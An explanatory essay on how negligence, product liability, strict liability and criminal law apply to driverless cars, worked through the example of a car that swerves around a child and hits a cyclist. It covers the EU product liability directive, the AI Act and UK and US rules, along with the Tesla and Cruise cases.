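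Burton and colleagues propose *tech neutrality*, the principle that tort law should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that is as risky as what it replaces. Under their proposal, a statute would treat an autonomous system as a person solely to make its user vicariously liable. A firm that replaced its couriers with robots would then pay for every injury that would have counted as negligence if a human courier had caused it. Burton and colleagues reject full legal personhood, which would let a robot own property and sue people. They also argue that stronger claims against manufacturers would not be enough, because the firm would still save money by replacing its couriers.

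Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car must compensate people the car injures. This works because car insurance is compulsory, but the Act doesn't cover someone hurt by a delivery robot on the pavement.

### A swerve that injures a cyclist

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 miles per hour when a child runs out 15 metres ahead. The car responds in half a second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs about 18 metres to stop. If it only braked, it would hit the child at about 15 miles per hour. Instead it swerves across the solid line, misses the child, and hits a cyclist coming the other way, breaking the cyclist's leg.

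| Claim | What the cyclist must prove | The defendant's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the manufacturer | The manufacturer designed or tested the car without reasonable care, and this caused the injury | It met industry standards and tested the car thoroughly |
| Product liability | The car was defective, and the defect caused the injury | No car could have handled that emergency more safely |
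| Strict liability for the car's operation | The car caused the injury | The cyclist was partly to blame |

If a person had been driving, a negligence case would concern a second or two on the road, and the court would make allowances for the emergency. A case against the manufacturer would concern its conduct months earlier, in an office or on a test track. The cyclist would have to identify something the manufacturer should have done differently, such as testing swerves with cyclists in the opposite lane. Burton and colleagues expect such claims to be difficult and costly. A manufacturer may even take a known risk if the product is as safe as it can be at reasonable cost and the danger is not out of proportion to the benefits.

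Product liability focuses on the car rather than the manufacturer's conduct, but that conduct can still matter. *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019), by the American law firm Skadden, notes that many states generally don't hold a manufacturer liable if it took reasonable care and the product was state of the art. In those states, the cyclist may still have to argue about whether the manufacturer took reasonable care.

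Strict liability for the car's operation is the easiest claim to prove, because the cyclist doesn't need to know why the car swerved. German law puts this liability on the keeper of a car, usually the owner, whether a person or software is driving.

The cyclist's own behaviour can still reduce the payment. Suppose the cyclist's losses are $100,000, and a court finds the cyclist 20% at fault for riding without lights. In American states with *comparative fault*, the cyclist gets $80,000. In some of these states, a person who is at least half at fault gets nothing. Under the older rule of *contributory negligence*, any fault reduces the payment to zero.

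### Judging software as a driver

Settling an ordinary crash by proving a defect in a neural network is expensive. Koopman's *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) argues for keeping product liability in its usual role and treating ordinary crashes as cases of careless driving.

*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a new legal category, the *computer driver*. If a computer driver drove negligently, the injured person could sue its manufacturer without having to find the flaw in the software. The usual rules on shared fault would still apply. In the US, the federal government would still regulate vehicles and the states would still regulate drivers.

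*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) sets out a model statute under which a computer driver is negligent if it takes less care than an attentive, unimpaired human driver would in similar circumstances. The statute would also protect people who take over from the software. A court could not find them partly at fault for what happens within a set time after the handover begins.

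Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that American courts automatically treat a driver as negligent for violating a traffic law without an excuse. The manufacturer would therefore need an excuse for the car crossing the solid line, such as the necessity defence. Koopman and Widen think computer drivers should obey traffic laws, and that companies that find a law too restrictive should lobby to change it.

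Like D'Amato and colleagues, Koopman and Widen would not let a car avoid hitting one person by endangering another who would have been safe had the car stayed on its path. Under this rule, if the car had detected the cyclist, it would have had to brake, even though it would then hit the child. Koopman and Widen concede that this is probably not the best policy in every case, but they consider it defensible until people agree on a better one.

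A good safety record would not excuse the swerve either. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but where every remaining death is caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. Few people would think the 90% reduction settled the matter for the victims' families.

The human standard is less helpful when the software reacts faster than any person. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 20 metres at 30 miles per hour, so an attentive driver might have hit the child before braking, and a court would probably not call that driver negligent. The software had time to act, and it hurt someone else. Comparing it with a careful person doesn't settle whether it acted well, because the person might have had no time to act.

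Under this standard, a company could also lose most of the lawsuits over its fleet's crashes even if the fleet is safer overall, because software and people make different mistakes. Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, cites the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner's observation that AI might miss a freak event that any human would have recognised. The fleet could therefore have few crashes, but mostly ones that attentive people would have avoided. Koopman and Widen would probably accept the company's liability for these crashes, because it still benefits from having fewer of them and the people it does hurt are no worse off than if a person had hit them.

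### Learned actions that the manufacturer did not foresee

People are normally liable in negligence only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. The manufacturer of the swerving car might truthfully say that no engineer predicted the swerve.

Common-law courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Any engineer can foresee that a car in the wrong lane may hit a cyclist. A manufacturer can therefore be at fault for a learned action it didn't foresee, if careful testing would have revealed the danger or a simple precaution would have prevented the harm.

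But foreseeing a kind of harm isn't enough to make someone negligent; otherwise nobody could sell cars. If the manufacturer had run thousands of varied tests with oncoming cyclists and fixed every failure, a court might well find that it had taken reasonable care and that the cyclist was unlucky. The manufacturer would be at fault for not knowing about the danger if it had never tested a swerve with anyone in the other lane.

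Liability is harder to settle for behaviour that appears only after release. Burton and colleagues explain that a manufacturer isn't negligent if the product was safe when it left the factory and there was no reason to expect it to become dangerous. The manufacturer may still have a duty to recall the product once the danger becomes apparent. This defence suits a robotaxi company poorly because, unlike a company that sells a machine and never sees it again, it still owns the cars, collects their data and decides when to update them.

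Kovac is concerned with systems that develop in ways their designers never intended, and with companies that couldn't pay for the damage. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. Suppose x is what a company spends on safety, p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident, and h is the harm an accident would cause. A company that must pay for everything chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) · h

Suppose a company spends x on safety and has an accident with probability p(x), causing harm h. If its assets y are less than h, it can't lose more than y, so it minimises x + p(x) · y rather than x + p(x) · h. It therefore spends less on safety than it would if it could pay for all the harm.

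Suppose an accident would cost €100 million and has a probability of 0.01/x, where x is the company's spending on safety in millions of euros. A company that could pay in full would spend €1 million on safety and have a 1% chance of an accident. A company with €4 million in assets would spend only €200,000 and have a 5% chance.

Kovac concludes that lawmakers need to regulate safety in advance, because the threat of lawsuits isn't enough to ensure it. Compulsory insurance would compensate victims, but it makes companies more careful only if insurers can tell how careful they are. The problem is less pressing for a robotaxi company with a rich parent than for a start-up, or for an AI agent whose owner hides behind a shell company. Kovac opposes making AI a legal person, and a robot with no assets would be judgment-proof.

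### Product liability in the European Union

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December that year to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). Cars already in service remain under the older rules.

The directive counts software as a product. It also treats a company as a manufacturer if it builds a product for its own use, so a robotaxi company can be liable even if it never sells a car. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer.

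A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it goes on sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect is due to software, an update or a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. This exception removes much of the protection for manufacturers that Burton and colleagues found in the British act, which implemented the EU's earlier directive.

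The one remaining defence for surprising behaviour is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The test is objective, so the defence fails if, for example, a standard simulation would have revealed a dangerous swerve, even if the manufacturer never ran one.

The directive also makes the cyclist's case easier to prove. Once the cyclist shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as the car's logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the cyclist shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

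Crossing the solid line might itself lead a court to presume that the vehicle was defective. Courts presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. New international regulations require manufacturers to demonstrate that driverless vehicles comply with traffic rules. If a court treated compliance as such a requirement, the company would have to show that the swerve was safe despite breaking the rule.

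The company can't reduce the cyclist's compensation by blaming the child, because a third party's act doesn't lower what the manufacturer owes, though the cyclist's own carelessness can. The directive also excludes property that people use only for work, so a courier could claim for a broken leg but not for a bicycle used only for deliveries.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems before any accident happens. They must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight, among other duties, and authorities can fine those who don't. The Act doesn't give someone injured by such a system a claim for compensation.

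These duties are not yet in force. An amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, extended the deadlines. The new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives the 2027 date.

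The European Commission has to take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes the rules for approving vehicles, but most of those requirements don't bind carmakers directly.

### Penalties when there is no driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after it made an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because the car had no driver.

California has since created a substitute. From 1 July 2026, under Assembly Bill 1777, police can issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the company, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine, but the department can act against the company's permits, which can cost the company much more than a ticket.

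Texas, more conventionally, treats the owner of the driving software as the operator for traffic offences, so police can cite a company. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that as many as five Waymo cars in Austin blocked police and emergency crews responding to a shooting. A ticket comes too late to help in such cases, but California's law also lets emergency services order companies to keep their cars out of an area.

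Fines designed for people may be too small to influence a fleet operator. Suppose rolling through a stop sign saves a company two cents' worth of time, and police catch one case in 100,000. A $200 ticket then costs the company an average of a fifth of a cent per violation, and the fine would have to exceed $2,000 to make stopping cheaper. Better access to data would do more than larger fines. If a regulator could search the cars' logs and found one violation in 100, a fine of just over $2 would be enough.

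Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. A regulator can withdraw the authorisation, fine the company or order it to correct a fault. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information.

The act holds automated vehicles to a higher standard than the average driver. They must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, as Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues explain in a report for the Department for Transport. The government has to turn this standard into a statement of safety principles. Csuvar and colleagues recommend more detailed measures of outcomes for different operating conditions, and more research on how to explain the standard to the public. The act counts a vehicle as driving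 legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so it doesn't require perfect obedience to traffic law.

Penalties for rule-breaking suit some kinds of driving better than others. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, distinguish control of behaviour from control of outcomes. Designers can specify how a car should stop at a stop sign, so it makes sense to control the behaviour. It is hard to specify how to merge into heavy traffic but easy to tell whether the merge went well, so it makes more sense to control the outcome. A ticket penalises behaviour, while liability puts a price on outcomes. Swerving to save a child resembles merging in this respect. If regulators counted every crossed line against a company's permit, without asking why the car crossed it, they would penalise good emergency driving along with bad.

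### Criminal negligence

A prosecutor usually has to show that a particular person was at fault, which is harder than getting compensation from a company. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) uses the term *negligence failure* for cases in which no one is guilty under the usual tests of awareness, foreseeability and risk-taking.

Part of the difficulty is deciding how specifically a person must have foreseen the harm. Everyone who puts a car on the road knows that it might hurt somebody. If that knowledge were enough for a conviction, every engineer at a car company would be at risk of prison. But if prosecutors had to prove that an engineer foresaw the particular swerve that caused the injury, they would hardly ever succeed.

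Incident reports make the second standard easier to meet. Many continental legal systems distinguish between people who accept that harm may result and people who unreasonably assume that it won't. Before the first report, a manager may belong to neither group, but a manager who has read ten reports of cars swerving at cyclists and leaves the software unchanged belongs to one of them.

Requiring a person to supervise the car at all times would provide a defendant, but Giannini and Kwik argue that it often cancels the benefits of automation and can make the supervisor a scapegoat. They recommend training and licensing users, and testing whether people can take back control in the time the law allows.

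### Verdicts and settlements

Penalties can fall unevenly, as they did after the Tempe crash. Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family less than two weeks after her death, and in 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for charging the company. They charged only the operator in the car.

A Florida jury divided the fault differently in August 2025. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, had run through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked vehicle while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

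The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver was careless. It is weaker evidence about driverless cars, because much of the dispute was about how Tesla designed and marketed a system that needs a driver's attention.

A San Francisco crash in October 2023 comes closer to the cyclist's case. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Koopman and Widen note that the crash may raise a question of comparative fault, since a human driver hit her first. Cruise settled, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million, so the court never had to answer that question.

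Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. Prosecutors could prove that people had written a misleading report far more easily than criminal negligence in the design of the pull-over manoeuvre, which was meant to make the car safe after a crash but caused some of the worst harm.

### Whether strict liability discourages departures that save lives

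*Self driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (2015) warned that manufacturers might hesitate to sell fully self-driving cars because they would be more likely to face lawsuits once there was no driver to sue. If strict liability made them more hesitant, it could delay cars that would prevent crashes.

The size of the effect depends on how safe the cars are. Waymo's published figures imply about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers. If each crash cost $100,000 and Waymo paid for every injury crash its cars were in, including those other people caused, it would pay seven cents a mile, a small part of a taxi fare. A company whose cars were as dangerous as human drivers would pay 38 cents a mile, which ought to make it hesitate.

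Punitive damages give a company more reason to worry. The $243 million that the Florida jury awarded against Tesla would cover injury costs of seven cents a mile for about 3.5 billion miles of driving. But punitive damages punish misconduct, so they depend on fault, not strict liability.

A fairer complaint is that a company pays for the harm its cars cause and receives nothing for the harm they prevent. Lawmakers could respond by applying negligence instead of strict liability once a company has shown that its cars are safer than a reasonable driver, but the company would then have less reason to improve them. Strict liability gives the company a reason to write a software update that could have prevented the cyclist's broken leg, even if no human driver could have prevented it.

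Liability can affect what a car does in an emergency. Suppose that braking in lane has a 60% chance of seriously injuring a child, that swerving has a 10% chance of seriously injuring a cyclist, and that either injury would cost €1 million. Under strict liability the company expects to pay €600,000 if the car brakes and €100,000 if it swerves, so it has good reason to design a car that swerves.

Now suppose the company pays only if it was at fault, and courts treat staying in lane as careful driving and crossing the line as negligent. Braking then costs the company nothing, while swerving still costs €100,000. Unlike strict liability, fault-based liability would therefore discourage swerving, the safer manoeuvre.

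The EU directive could have a similar bias, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect caused by complying with legal requirements. If a car stayed behind the solid line and hit the child, the company might try to use this defence. The defence would be weak wherever the law excuses crossing the line in an emergency, so lawmakers have a practical reason to make such exceptions explicit.

Strict liability gives designers the right incentives only if the compensation courts award reflects the seriousness of the harm. A victim who needs care for life can receive more than the family of someone who dies. A company that trained its cars purely to minimise payouts might therefore produce a car that selects a fatal crash over a disabling one. Priorities such as Germany's rule that human life comes first have to bind the designer directly, because compensation doesn't reliably reflect them.
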